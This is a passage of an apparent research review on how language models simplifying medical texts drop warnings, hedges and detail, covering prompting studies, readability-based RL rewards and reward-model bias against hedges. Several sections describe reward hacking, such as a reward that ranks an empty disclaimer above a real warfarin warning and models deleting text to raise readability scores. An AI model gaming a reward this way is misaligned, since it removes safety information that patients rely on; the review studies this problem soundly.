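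Models also omit information when nobody asks them for simpler language. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch hospital in April 2025, in which clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing who had written which. The summaries were for doctors, so they had no reading level to meet. The model's versions had a median completeness of 4.5 out of 5, against 5 for the physicians', but were more concise and about equally correct. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on a model's summaries of patients' records. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than something the model had invented.

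In *The role of large language models in improving the readability*, Romoff, Brunette and colleagues (2025) came close to separating summarizing from simplifying. They gave three chatbots 19 spine articles from a website for orthopaedic patients. Their first prompt was "Please summarize the following", without specifying a grade level or length. They then wrote "I don't understand, please clarify" and, after the reply, said they still did not understand. The original articles averaged 1,269 words and a grade level of 9.5. The table compares each reply with the original.

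| Prompt | Average words removed | Change in grade, ChatGPT | Change in grade, Gemini | Change in grade, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 1,019 to 1,071 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Clarify | 1,102 to 1,133 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Clarify again | 1,114 to 1,129 | −3.5 | −1.9 | −2.3 |

When asked for a summary, the chatbots cut more than 80% of the words and made the text harder to read, although the rise in grade for Copilot could have been due to chance. They did most of their shortening before anyone asked for easier language, and nearly all of the later improvement in grade came with little further cutting. Romoff and colleagues reported that accuracy remained stable, but their scale deducted points for false statements and not for missing ones, so a 250-word summary could omit every contraindication in an article and still get full marks.

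In both studies of discharge summaries, the texts became about 80% shorter and reviewers reported safety concerns at a rate of 18 in 100, but the change in reading level differed. Zaretsky and colleagues lowered the reading level by almost five grades, while the instructions tested by Stanceski and colleagues scored 10.1 on the SMOG formula, barely lower than the originals' 10.7. The studies used different models, formulas and definitions of a safety concern, so the matching rates are partly a coincidence. Still, the results from Stanceski and colleagues show that a model can lose important follow-up advice without getting much closer to the sixth-grade target.

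*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* compares summarised and full-length AI simplifications of cancer scan reports. In open comments, readers pointed out incorrect statements 28 times and missing information ten times. The comments about incorrect statements were split almost evenly between the two versions (13 and 15), so neither seems to have been much safer in that respect. Voluntary comments are a poor measure of missing information because readers can only mention omissions they notice.

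#### Changing only the grade

Lee and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the requested grade when a model rewrites an existing text. Their prompts differed only in the grade requested, and none set a length limit or asked for a summary. Texts written for lower grades tended to be somewhat shorter, but the correlation was weak (0.25). The versions of the spine report at grades 13, 11 and 7 had 220, 200 and 141 words, all longer than the original. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that asking this model for a lower grade did harm in itself.

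Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026) found no such clear effect in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, a study of ten uncommon retinal conditions. They asked three chatbots for patient information on each condition and limited every answer to two paragraphs. One version of the prompt requested no particular reading level, and the other requested a seventh-grade level. Three retina specialists then rated each text for completeness from 1 to 5.

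| Model | Grade, no level requested | Grade, seventh requested | Completeness, no level requested | Completeness, seventh requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.1 | 10.3 | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Gemini | 14.8 | 7.9 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Copilot | 14.6 | 10.8 | 3.95 | 3.80 |

Each grade is the average of four readability formulas. Completeness declined slightly for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only ten texts per model for each prompt, a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. The texts from ChatGPT and Copilot also stayed above grade 10, so they barely reached the range where Lee and colleagues found a clear decline.

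The two-paragraph limit may also have hidden part of the effect. If it had already forced details out of the harder versions, asking for a lower grade level would have removed fewer. The specialists' comments fit this explanation. In the seventh-grade texts, the omission they noted most often was long-term surveillance, the regular check-ups a patient needs for years afterwards, but they also noticed missing information about long-term monitoring in the texts with no requested level. These omissions could matter a great deal for a disease such as retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer. The chatbots had no source text to work from, so the specialists judged completeness by their own expectations.

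*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested how adding content requirements to a prompt affects reading grade, using three models that turned health records into narratives for patients. The added requirements raised the Flesch–Kincaid grade for all three. For GPT-4o, the increase was about 1.4 standard deviations, a large effect, and its sentences became grammatically more complex. The narratives also mentioned more medical terms in total, but fewer per hundred words, because they were longer. More medical terms do not necessarily mean more caveats. Still, the result suggests that a model following stricter content instructions will tend to miss a low grade target, and that a clinic that rejects texts above grade 6 may reject the more informative ones.

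#### Length without a stated limit

None of these experiments changed a length limit while keeping everything else the same, so its separate effect remains unknown. The study by Will and colleagues suggests that chatbots may shorten a text even without being told to. Their prompt mentioned only the fifth-grade level. Claude's rewrites nevertheless had similar average lengths whatever the length of the source:

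| Source of the articles | Original words | Words in Claude's version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Cancer Society | 954 | 248 | 74% |
| American Heart Association | 663 | 244 | 63% |
| American Stroke Association | 411 | 231 | 44% |

The results converged on about 240 words, which the fifth-grade target alone does not obviously explain. The chatbot seems to have fitted each article to its usual answer length. If so, the longest articles would lose the most text, although they may well contain the most warnings. The other two chatbots also cut the articles to between about 200 and 250 words, but the paper lists identical word counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, probably because of a copying error.

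Dividing the source into parts can counteract this tendency. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain each of 20 German discharge summaries for heart patients in simple language, either as a whole or in four sections: diagnoses, the course of the illness, medicines and recommendations. They set no length limit. The originals had a median of 287 words, the versions produced as a whole 382, and those produced section by section 866.

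The section-by-section rewrites were longer than the whole-text rewrites and at least as readable. On a German formula that expresses reading difficulty as a school grade level, the originals scored 13.9, the whole-text rewrites 10.4 and the section-by-section rewrites 9.9. Doctors agreed that the text was complete in 78% of their ratings of the whole-text rewrites and 92% of their ratings of the section-by-section rewrites, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The model left out medicine doses only when it processed the whole text at once.

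This is the best evidence among these studies that a text can become easier and more complete at the same time. But neither version came near grade 6, and the section-by-section versions were no more accurate. One rewrite described two previously blocked blood vessels as currently blocked. The doctors also worried that patients would find the texts too long, and tripling the length of every document would bring back the problem that led writers to shorten leaflets.

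### Results from older models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Models improved even during that period. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed, clinicians rated GPT-4's accuracy at an average of 4.77 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's at only 4.09. Current models would probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as doubling a dose or placing a lower-back bone in the neck, as one of Lee and colleagues' rewrites did.

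A recent paper may have tested older models. Cohen and colleagues published their study in August 2026 but collected the answers to patients' questions in January 2025. *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, from September 2026, tested models including Gemini 1.5, which was already in use in 2024. Its human raters judged that 71% of the summaries from the best combination of model and prompt could go to patients without supervision. The remaining 29% is not a good estimate of the failure rate a clinic would see with a model chosen today.

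Comparisons within a study are likely to remain useful for longer than its error rates. Romoff and colleagues got short texts because they asked for summaries, while Rust and colleagues got fuller ones by submitting a section at a time. A more capable model may better identify which points matter, but it may also follow a flawed prompt more closely. If a clinic asks for one page at a sixth-grade level without mentioning warnings, the model still has to choose what to cut from a 1,500-word document.

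## Training a model to improve its readability score

Training changes everything a model writes afterwards, whereas a prompt asking for sixth-grade English affects only one text. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely, whether the rewards come from human ratings or a readability formula.

Suppose three answers to a question about a drug receive rewards of −8, −5 and −2. Training makes the third answer more likely, even if it is the only one without a necessary warning, because the warning affects training only through the reward.

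### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control, a principle now called Goodhart's law. In readability, the regularity is that texts with lower grades tend to be easier to understand, but in Duffy and U'Ren's experiments, rewriting passages to lower the grade hardly helped readers.

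A patient needs a text that is understandable and contains the necessary information. If the reward measures only how easy the text looks, any edit that makes it look even slightly easier raises the reward, no matter how much information it removes. The risk that a trained model will drop a warning is greatest when cutting the warning raises the reward more than rewording it would, though Goodhart's law does not imply that every trained model will drop warnings.

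A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in its reward to score well while behaving in an undesired way. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that produced long lists of emotional words, because extra words could match the right answer and the reward did not penalize synonyms. *RLDE* (2026), which presents a document-editing system, gives deleting text to increase readability as an example of reward hacking.

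### The RepQA reward

The most direct test in medicine comes from a team at Yale. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, trained three language models to answer patients' questions with this reward:

r = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × technical-term share + γ × triviality penalty)

The grade is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, and the technical-term share is the percentage of words that appear on a list of 2,058 medical terms. The triviality penalty is 1 if a language model judge labels the answer useless, for example because it only rephrases the question, and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β are both 1, and γ is 50, so a useless answer scores far worse than a difficult one.

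The reward contains no term for accuracy or completeness. The 36,060 training questions had no reference answers, so there was nothing to check the models' answers against. An answer with some useful information could avoid the triviality penalty no matter what it left out.

This reward penalizes technical terms heavily. In a 50-word answer, one technical term makes up 2% of the words. If the share is counted in percentage points, that term lowers the reward as much as missing the target by two grades. The table applies the reward to the warfarin leaflet, assuming that "anticoagulant" and "warfarin" are the only words on the list.

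| What the leaflet contains | Grade | Technical-term share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original warning | 4.91 | 7.1% | −8.24 |
| A plain warning with "kidney disease" and "warfarin" | 2.30 | 2.9% | −6.64 |
| A plain warning with "bad kidneys" and no mention of warfarin | 1.14 | 0% | −4.86 |
| No warning | 1.50 | 0% | −4.50 |
| "Ask your doctor if you have any questions" instead of the warning | 2.35 | 0% | −3.65 |

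The version with an empty disclaimer scores best and the original warning scores worst because the reward penalizes technical terms. If the reward counted only the distance from grade 6, the order would be reversed, and the original would score best, at −1.09, because the other versions are too far below the target.

Qiu and colleagues trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Standard GRPO spreads the reward evenly over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The team also developed a variant that gives tokens in technical terms three times the weight of other tokens when it distributes the technical-term part of the reward, so the penalty falls most heavily on words such as the names of drugs and diseases.

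### How RepQA measures accuracy

For testing, Qiu and colleagues collected 533 questions and reference answers from 27 online health resources, and specialists in nursing and public health reviewed them. GPT-4.1 then turned each pair into a multiple-choice question. To grade a model's answer, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer the multiple-choice question using only the text of that answer. They designed the questions so that GPT-4o-mini could answer them from the reference answer but not from an irrelevant text. Accuracy is the share of questions GPT-4o-mini answered correctly.

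This test can detect missing information, but it does not target caveats. The instructions for GPT-4.1 specified difficult questions and plausible wrong options but did not mention warnings, conditions or uncertainty. A caveat affects the result only if the reference answer includes it and GPT-4.1's question covers it. The test uses only one question per answer, so an answer can lose several caveats and still count as accurate.

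The test may even penalize extra information. GPT-4.1 could use true statements as wrong options if they did not follow from the reference answer. If a model included such a statement, GPT-4o-mini might choose that wrong option.

### Results for LLaMA and Qwen

On average, the token-weighted variant lowered the grade level by 41.4% and the technical-term share by 73.3% compared with the original models. The table shows percent accuracy for two of these models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column averages the four categories, weighted by number of questions.

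| Model and method | Advice | Facts | Definitions | Reasons | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 72.33 | 71.60 | 91.04 | 76.81 | 75.6 |
| LLaMA, prompted for simple language | 72.96 | 74.56 | 86.57 | 82.61 | 77.7 |
| LLaMA, standard GRPO | 69.81 | 69.82 | 89.55 | 76.81 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA, token-weighted GRPO | 64.78 | 68.04 | 85.07 | 75.36 | 71.1 |
| Qwen, original | 85.53 | 79.28 | 92.54 | 86.23 | 84.6 |
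| Qwen, prompted for simple language | 69.81 | 69.23 | 85.07 | 79.71 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, token-weighted GRPO | 75.47 | 76.33 | 91.04 | 82.61 | 79.5 |

For LLaMA, token-weighted training gave the lowest accuracy in every category. On questions asking for advice, accuracy fell from 72.96% with prompting (116 of 159 correct) to 64.78% (103 of 159). Standard GRPO reduced accuracy less, which suggests that the extra pressure on technical terms was harmful.

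For Qwen, token-weighted training beat prompting in every category. It raised accuracy on advice from 69.81% to 75.47%, still below the original model's 85.53%. The third model, BioMistral 7B, which specializes in medicine, was less accurate on facts, definitions and reasons with training than with prompting.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that training for readability often reduces accuracy. The comparison with the original models supports this, since both LLaMA and Qwen lost accuracy in all four categories. But a developer who has already decided to use simple language has to choose between prompting and training, and the better option differed between the two models. The results therefore do not establish that training for readability always loses more information than prompting for it.

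The target of grade 6 may explain part of the disagreement. When prompted, Qwen answered requests for advice at grade 3.57, below the target. Training raised this to 5.29, because the reward penalizes text that is too easy as much as text that is too hard. LLaMA was less accurate on advice after training than when prompted, but a falling grade cannot explain this, because its grade hardly changed, from 5.23 to 5.39. The halving of its technical-term share, from 2.71% to 1.37%, might explain it, but Qwen's accuracy rose even though its share fell further, from 2.32% to 0.90%.

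The prompt asked for answers of about 63 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and this limit may also explain some of the information Qwen lost under prompting. All three models are small and date from 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### The cholesterol-drug example

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the lower accuracy with an answer about cholesterol drugs. The original model's answer included several drug classes, among them statins, bile-acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors. After token-weighted training, the answer still included statins but merged the other classes into one general sentence.

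The reward encourages leaving out the names of the alternative drugs because they are long and technical. Some patients would not miss them, but the omission matters to someone who has stopped taking statins because of muscle pain and might use the list to ask about another drug. However, the edit did not remove a contraindication or a sign that calls for urgent care. RepQA is therefore good evidence that training on readability can remove useful medical information, but only indirect evidence that it removes caveats.

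### An earlier reward for news summaries

An earlier experiment outside medicine provides evidence from human readers. In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023) trained a model to summarize news articles at a requested Flesch reading ease score. The reward was 1 for hitting the requested score exactly, about 0.61 for missing it by 10 points and 0.14 for missing it by 20.

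At the easiest level, 90, this training raised the average score from 67.6 to 77.8. People then compared summaries in sets of three and picked the most and least readable and the most and least informative. The researchers used these choices to calculate ratings, similar to chess ratings, that started at 25.

| Requested score | Readability before | Readability after | Informativeness before | Informativeness after |
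|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (11-year-old) | 33.39 | 34.71 | 21.19 | 7.93 |
| 70 (middle school) | 23.30 | 31.13 | 29.00 | 21.75 |
| 50 (high school) | 22.83 | 29.46 | 31.88 | 23.69 |
| 30 (college) | 25.43 | 29.99 | 24.59 | 26.14 |

At the easiest level, people rated the summaries as hardly more readable but much less informative. This fits Goodhart's law, since the readability score improved much more clearly than readability itself. At the middle levels there was a real trade-off, because people rated the summaries as more readable but less informative. Both ratings rose only at college level.

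Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a reward based only on readability risks "degenerate solutions" and tried adding a measure of factual consistency. When that measure made up 65% of the reward, the summaries overlapped slightly more with those written by people, but their score on a separate test of factual accuracy stayed at 0.64. The added measure checks only whether the content of the summary resembles something in the source, so a summary could omit an important warning without losing points.

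### Training on examples

Developers can also control readability without using it as a reward. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaMA 3 model on texts at different reading levels, together with instructions specifying the level. The model learns to imitate these texts, so training does not reward shortcuts to a better score.

Across three medical datasets, the resulting model missed the requested grade by an average of 2.00 levels, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4. Experts preferred its texts in 71.7% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 23.3%. The easiest texts received lower accuracy ratings in the study, although Tran and colleagues say that the method adjusts complexity "without compromising meaning". The table shows these ratings, out of 5, averaged over the three datasets.

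| Requested grade | MedReadCtrl | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 4.57 | 4.17 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 4.42 |
| 11 | 4.70 | 4.58 |

MedReadCtrl was more accurate than GPT-4 at every level, which shows that better control of readability does not have to reduce accuracy. But its rating fell by almost half a point between grade 8 and grade 2. The ratings also do not measure completeness separately. In one of the three tasks, the model only had to write a statement that follows from the source, and such a statement can be true while leaving out most of the source.

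Ferreira, Almeida and Matos (2025), in *A Framework for Fine-Grained Complexity Control in Health Answer Generation*, used a similar method with 184,843 answers at 21 levels of complexity. Before training, they compared each rewritten answer with its original and removed rewrites that failed checks of content and accuracy. This filtering lets developers protect information in the training examples. Ratings of factual accuracy stayed fairly stable across the levels, but a language model produced them by playing patients and professionals.

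### Rankings that include readability scores

Readability scores can influence developers even when models are not trained on them. BioLaySumm, a research competition held in 2023, 2024 and 2025, asks teams to build systems that write relevant, readable and factual summaries of biomedical texts for lay readers. If a ranking combines these qualities into one number, a team can move up by gaining more on readability than it loses on relevance and factuality.

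Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, show how this can happen. They used radiology reports from the 2025 competition but made their own test set and ranking, which averaged three measures each of relevance, readability and factuality. They compared two versions of BioBART, a biomedical language model, one of which first extracted important medical terms from the report.

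| Measure | Without term extraction | With term extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 7.29 | 6.09 |
| Word overlap with the reference summary | 0.544 | 0.534 |
| Support for the summary's claims in the report | 0.663 | 0.630 |
| Agreement on clinical findings | 0.934 | 0.926 |
| Overall average | 0.913 | 0.919 |

All six measures of relevance and factuality fell slightly, including one that penalizes missing findings, but all three readability measures improved. Evgin and colleagues therefore ranked the version with term extraction first. Recalculating their average without the Flesch–Kincaid grade reverses the order. The drops in relevance and factuality may not matter to patients, but a serious omission that affected few reports would also lower the scores only slightly.

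The average also depends on which systems are compared, because Evgin and colleagues rescaled each measure between the worst and best systems. The same summaries from the winning version scored 0.919 against other trained systems and 0.970 when the comparison included weaker ones. A very poor system can stretch the scale for one measure and make real differences between the other systems look small.

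### Adding completeness to the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward a model for keeping information as well as for simplifying the text. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Phatak and colleagues that trained a model to simplify medical text with a reward for a better Flesch–Kincaid score, simpler vocabulary and preserved content. The idea is older than RepQA, but recent methods can check content in more detail.

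*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains a model using GRPO with a reward based on individual claims. A summary scores well if it covers the claims it should include and the source supports the claims it makes. Training improved both coverage and support on two sets of clinical texts, and GPT-5 found fewer omissions in the trained model's output than in that of a model without this training. The reward had no readability term, so the result does not show whether the model could keep the same information at a sixth-grade reading level.

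*ASCRIBE* (2026) trains small models to write clinical notes in Thai, using rewards for completeness and factual support and a separate reward for clinical significance. The separate reward is promising because a measure that counts every claim equally can give a contraindication no more weight than an appointment date.

Another approach rewards medical terms instead of penalizing them. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) combines a language model judge with a measure of how many medical concepts an answer shares with the reference answer. On medical exam questions, the small model Phi-3-mini reached 70.0% exact matches with the combined reward, versus 66.7% with the judge alone and 59.2% with concept overlap alone. Its word overlap with the reference answers also rose, from 0.162 with the judge alone to 0.202. But training failed for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B in every configuration.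 Exam answers also do not have to be easy for patients to read.

A model can also exploit a reward for completeness. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared two ways of scoring medical answers against a list of criteria. One model earned credit for meeting criteria, while the other also lost credit for incorrect content. The first model wrote longer answers and earned higher rewards in training (about 0.79 versus 0.75), but it did worse on medical tests (an average of 49.3 versus 51.5). A reward that counted only the warnings included in a leaflet would create the same problem, since the writer's safest strategy would be to list every conceivable warning.

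Developers sometimes penalize short texts to keep a model from deleting too much. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the reward for answers under 50 characters. *RLDE* gives readability 40% of its reward and uses penalties for lost meaning and length to prevent "catastrophic deletion". Such penalties can stop a model from deleting most of a document, but they protect a single caveat poorly. Removing the 16-word warfarin warning from a 400-word leaflet shortens it by only 4%.

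A penalty for each missing caveat would address the problem more directly. Under the RepQA reward, the leaflet with the empty disclaimer scores about 3 points better than the plain warning that mentions kidney disease and warfarin. A larger penalty for losing the warning would therefore reverse their order. However, if the program that checks for the warning also accepts "bad kidneys" and "blood thinner", the vaguer warning with those words would score best, and training would favour it.

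## Professional tone, confidence and the treatment of hedges

Deleting "may" barely improves a text's Flesch–Kincaid score. If models drop hedges anyway, one possible cause is that people give higher ratings to text that sounds confident. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so models can learn to write that way.

Perceived professionalism is how expert, polished and confident a text seems to a rater. It is unrelated to RepQA's "professional score", which only measures the share of medical terms. Raters can judge fluency, structure, tone and vocabulary at a glance, but they can notice that a leaflet lacks a warning about a warfarin interaction only if they know about the interaction or compare the leaflet with its source.

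### Technical vocabulary

Long technical words make a readability score worse but can make a text seem more expert. To measure how raters respond to vocabulary and tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, or to use either technical terms or only short words, as if talking to a child. Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) rated the quality of the answers, and others rated how assertive and complex they were. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity.

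Raters tended to find the simpler answers less assertive, so a model that writes for a sixth-grader might seem less professional even if it keeps every fact. But these are correlations, and better answers may sound more confident. When the researchers checked the answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones, so raters had some reason to trust those answers.

Automated graders can favour jargon even more than people do. One kind, the reward model, learns from people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer. Developers then use its scores as the reward when training another model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models and several language model judges with human raters, and found that both kinds of grader favoured answers containing jargon or vague statements more often than the raters did.

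Readability scores and professional tone threaten different caveats. "Do not take this with an anticoagulant such as warfarin" scores at a high reading grade level because of its long words, but it sounds expert and firm. In "The drug may reduce falls", the word "may" barely affects the readability score, but a rater could take it for hesitation. A developer who optimizes for both readability and professional tone therefore has a reason to cut both kinds of caveat.

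### Errors in assertive text

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors and distortions of the source material whatever the tone, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers' judgments are an imperfect standard because the researchers designed the experiment.

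In a separate test on 900 answers, refusing to answer lowered the overall quality rating most, much more than factual errors did. None of the ten error types on the crowdworkers' list covered omissions, so a summary that left out a warning could pass every check.

### Hedges in training data and reward models

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedges in four public datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% versus 2.72%). The raters seem to have preferred plain statements to either kind of phrase.

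The pattern was much clearer in a reward model trained on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", −1.86.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one from the earlier study, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. All five tended to give a wrong answer a lower score when it was hedged. Hedging a correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

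Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models, by finding and removing a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers. Each model then tended to favour the direct version on questions it had judged correctly and the hedged version on questions it had got wrong, as a good grader should.

Replacing human raters with a language model judge does not avoid the problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it examined, including GPT-4o, were biased against phrases that signal how certain an answer is, especially those that express doubt.

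### What readers infer from a missing hedge

Readers tend to interpret a statement without a hedge as confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw trivia questions and the opening words of a model's answers, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on answers that began with a plain phrase, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. GRADE's certainty wording depends on readers making the same inference.

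This inference is risky when a model's tone does not reflect its certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between models' internal certainty and the assertiveness of their texts.

Most of these experiments used hedges that express the speaker's own doubt, such as "I'm not sure", rather than uncertainty in the evidence, such as "the drug may reduce falls". *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of a language model that hedged its search answers. When the hedges were in the first person, users' own answers became more accurate, but users had less confidence in the model's answers and were less willing to act on them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. Raters may therefore be less likely to penalize GRADE's "may" than "I'm not sure", but readers may also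 pay less attention to it.

### Lay judgments of medical answers

Lay readers can find inaccurate medical answers as convincing as a doctor's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions from the public that doctors had already answered on a website. Four physicians sorted the model's answers by accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

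| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | Understood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.97 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 4.48 |

The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on all four measures, though only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Length and readability are unlikely explanations, because the three groups of answers did not differ significantly in word count or Flesch reading ease.

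One pair of answers shows that a polished reply can omit caveats that a poorly written one includes. An American football player asked how to tape his hands to prevent injuries. The doctor's reply was rambling and full of typing errors, but it warned that rolled-up tape can cut off circulation and that an injury needs medical attention. GPT-3's tidy paragraph contained neither warning. Shekar and colleagues report only average ratings, so it is unclear which answer readers preferred.

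A more recent survey found that readers were better at spotting bad advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower than in accurate advice on a seven-point scale. For each accurate answer, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that it was accurate, compared with 11% to 36% for each inaccurate one.

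Tone had little effect in this survey, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. They rated how confident the answers sounded out of 7, giving about 4 to three wrong answers written in a confident style and 4.9 to 5.7 to the accurate answers written in a tentative style. Participants may have judged confidence partly by whether they believed the advice.

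More people accepted a tentative wrong answer than any other wrong answer. When the question described a headache and disturbed vision, 36% considered the reply "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" accurate. Only 11% accepted the confident claim that heartburn is never dangerous. The difference may be due to the content, since Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone and accuracy independently. They also classified the answers themselves without having a clinician check them, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. The survey is therefore weak evidence that tone does not matter, but it shows that lay readers can recognize some dangerous reassurance.

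### Patients' ratings of a simplified brain scan report

Patients do not necessarily find technical language more professional. In a randomized, blinded study, *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area a fictitious brain MRI report. Half read a conventional version, and half read a version simplified by GPT-4o. The participants did not know that AI was involved.

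| Scale (1–5) | Conventional report | Simplified report |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 2.17 | 4.00 |
| Tone and trust | 2.83 | 4.03 |
| Usability | 2.49 | 4.05 |
| Overall impression | 2.05 | 4.21 |

All four differences were large and statistically significant. The tone and trust scale included a question about professionalism and trustworthiness, so participants seem to have found the plain version more professional. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were judging general texts, while these participants were trying to understand a medical report. To such readers, a clear explanation may seem more professional than unexplained jargon.

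The study included no comprehension test, so the ratings do not show whether patients understood the report correctly. The tone and trust scale also gave a higher score when participants felt less uncertain after reading. A text could therefore score higher by leaving out real diagnostic uncertainty.

The simplified report removed some hedges, replacing limited findings with more definite explanations. It attributed the patient's headache to a meningioma, a usually benign tumour, although the original had not established the cause. It turned nonspecific thickening in a sinus into mild chronic inflammation, and described the brain's blood supply as normal because the images of the blood vessels were unremarkable. A patient who believes that the tumour explains the headache might reasonably stop looking for another cause.

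Two radiologists with more than ten years' experience had approved this version after checking whether it preserved the clinical meaning and whether anything relevant was missing or added. The study used only one report, so it cannot show how often such changes occur, but it shows that a text containing them can pass expert review and receive excellent ratings.

### Broader conclusions in models' summaries

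Models also remove limits from research findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broader if it made any of three changes:

- from a statement about particular or quantified groups to one about a whole category
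- from the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, to the present
- from a description of results to a recommendation

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts gained such a conclusion when the six newer models summarized them. The first prompt asked for a summary, and the second also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
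|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

These figures understate the tendency to broaden conclusions, because 20 of the abstracts already contained a broad one. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA broadened 73 of the other 80. Every model in the table that received both prompts, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broadened more conclusions when asked for accuracy. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's readers.

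Some of the changes matter more than others. One trial found that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which drops the time limit and adds a general claim about safety. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" also counted as broadening, but few patients would act differently because of it. The rates of broadening therefore don't measure how often summaries lose clinically important caveats.

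They also do not measure lost hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often still contained words such as "may" or "suggests", so a model can keep the hedge while dropping the limit on whom the evidence covers. They suggest that human raters may have taught models to write this way by favouring confident, widely applicable answers, but did not test this. They collected the newer summaries in March 2025, so the rankings do not apply to current models.

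### The decline of medical disclaimers

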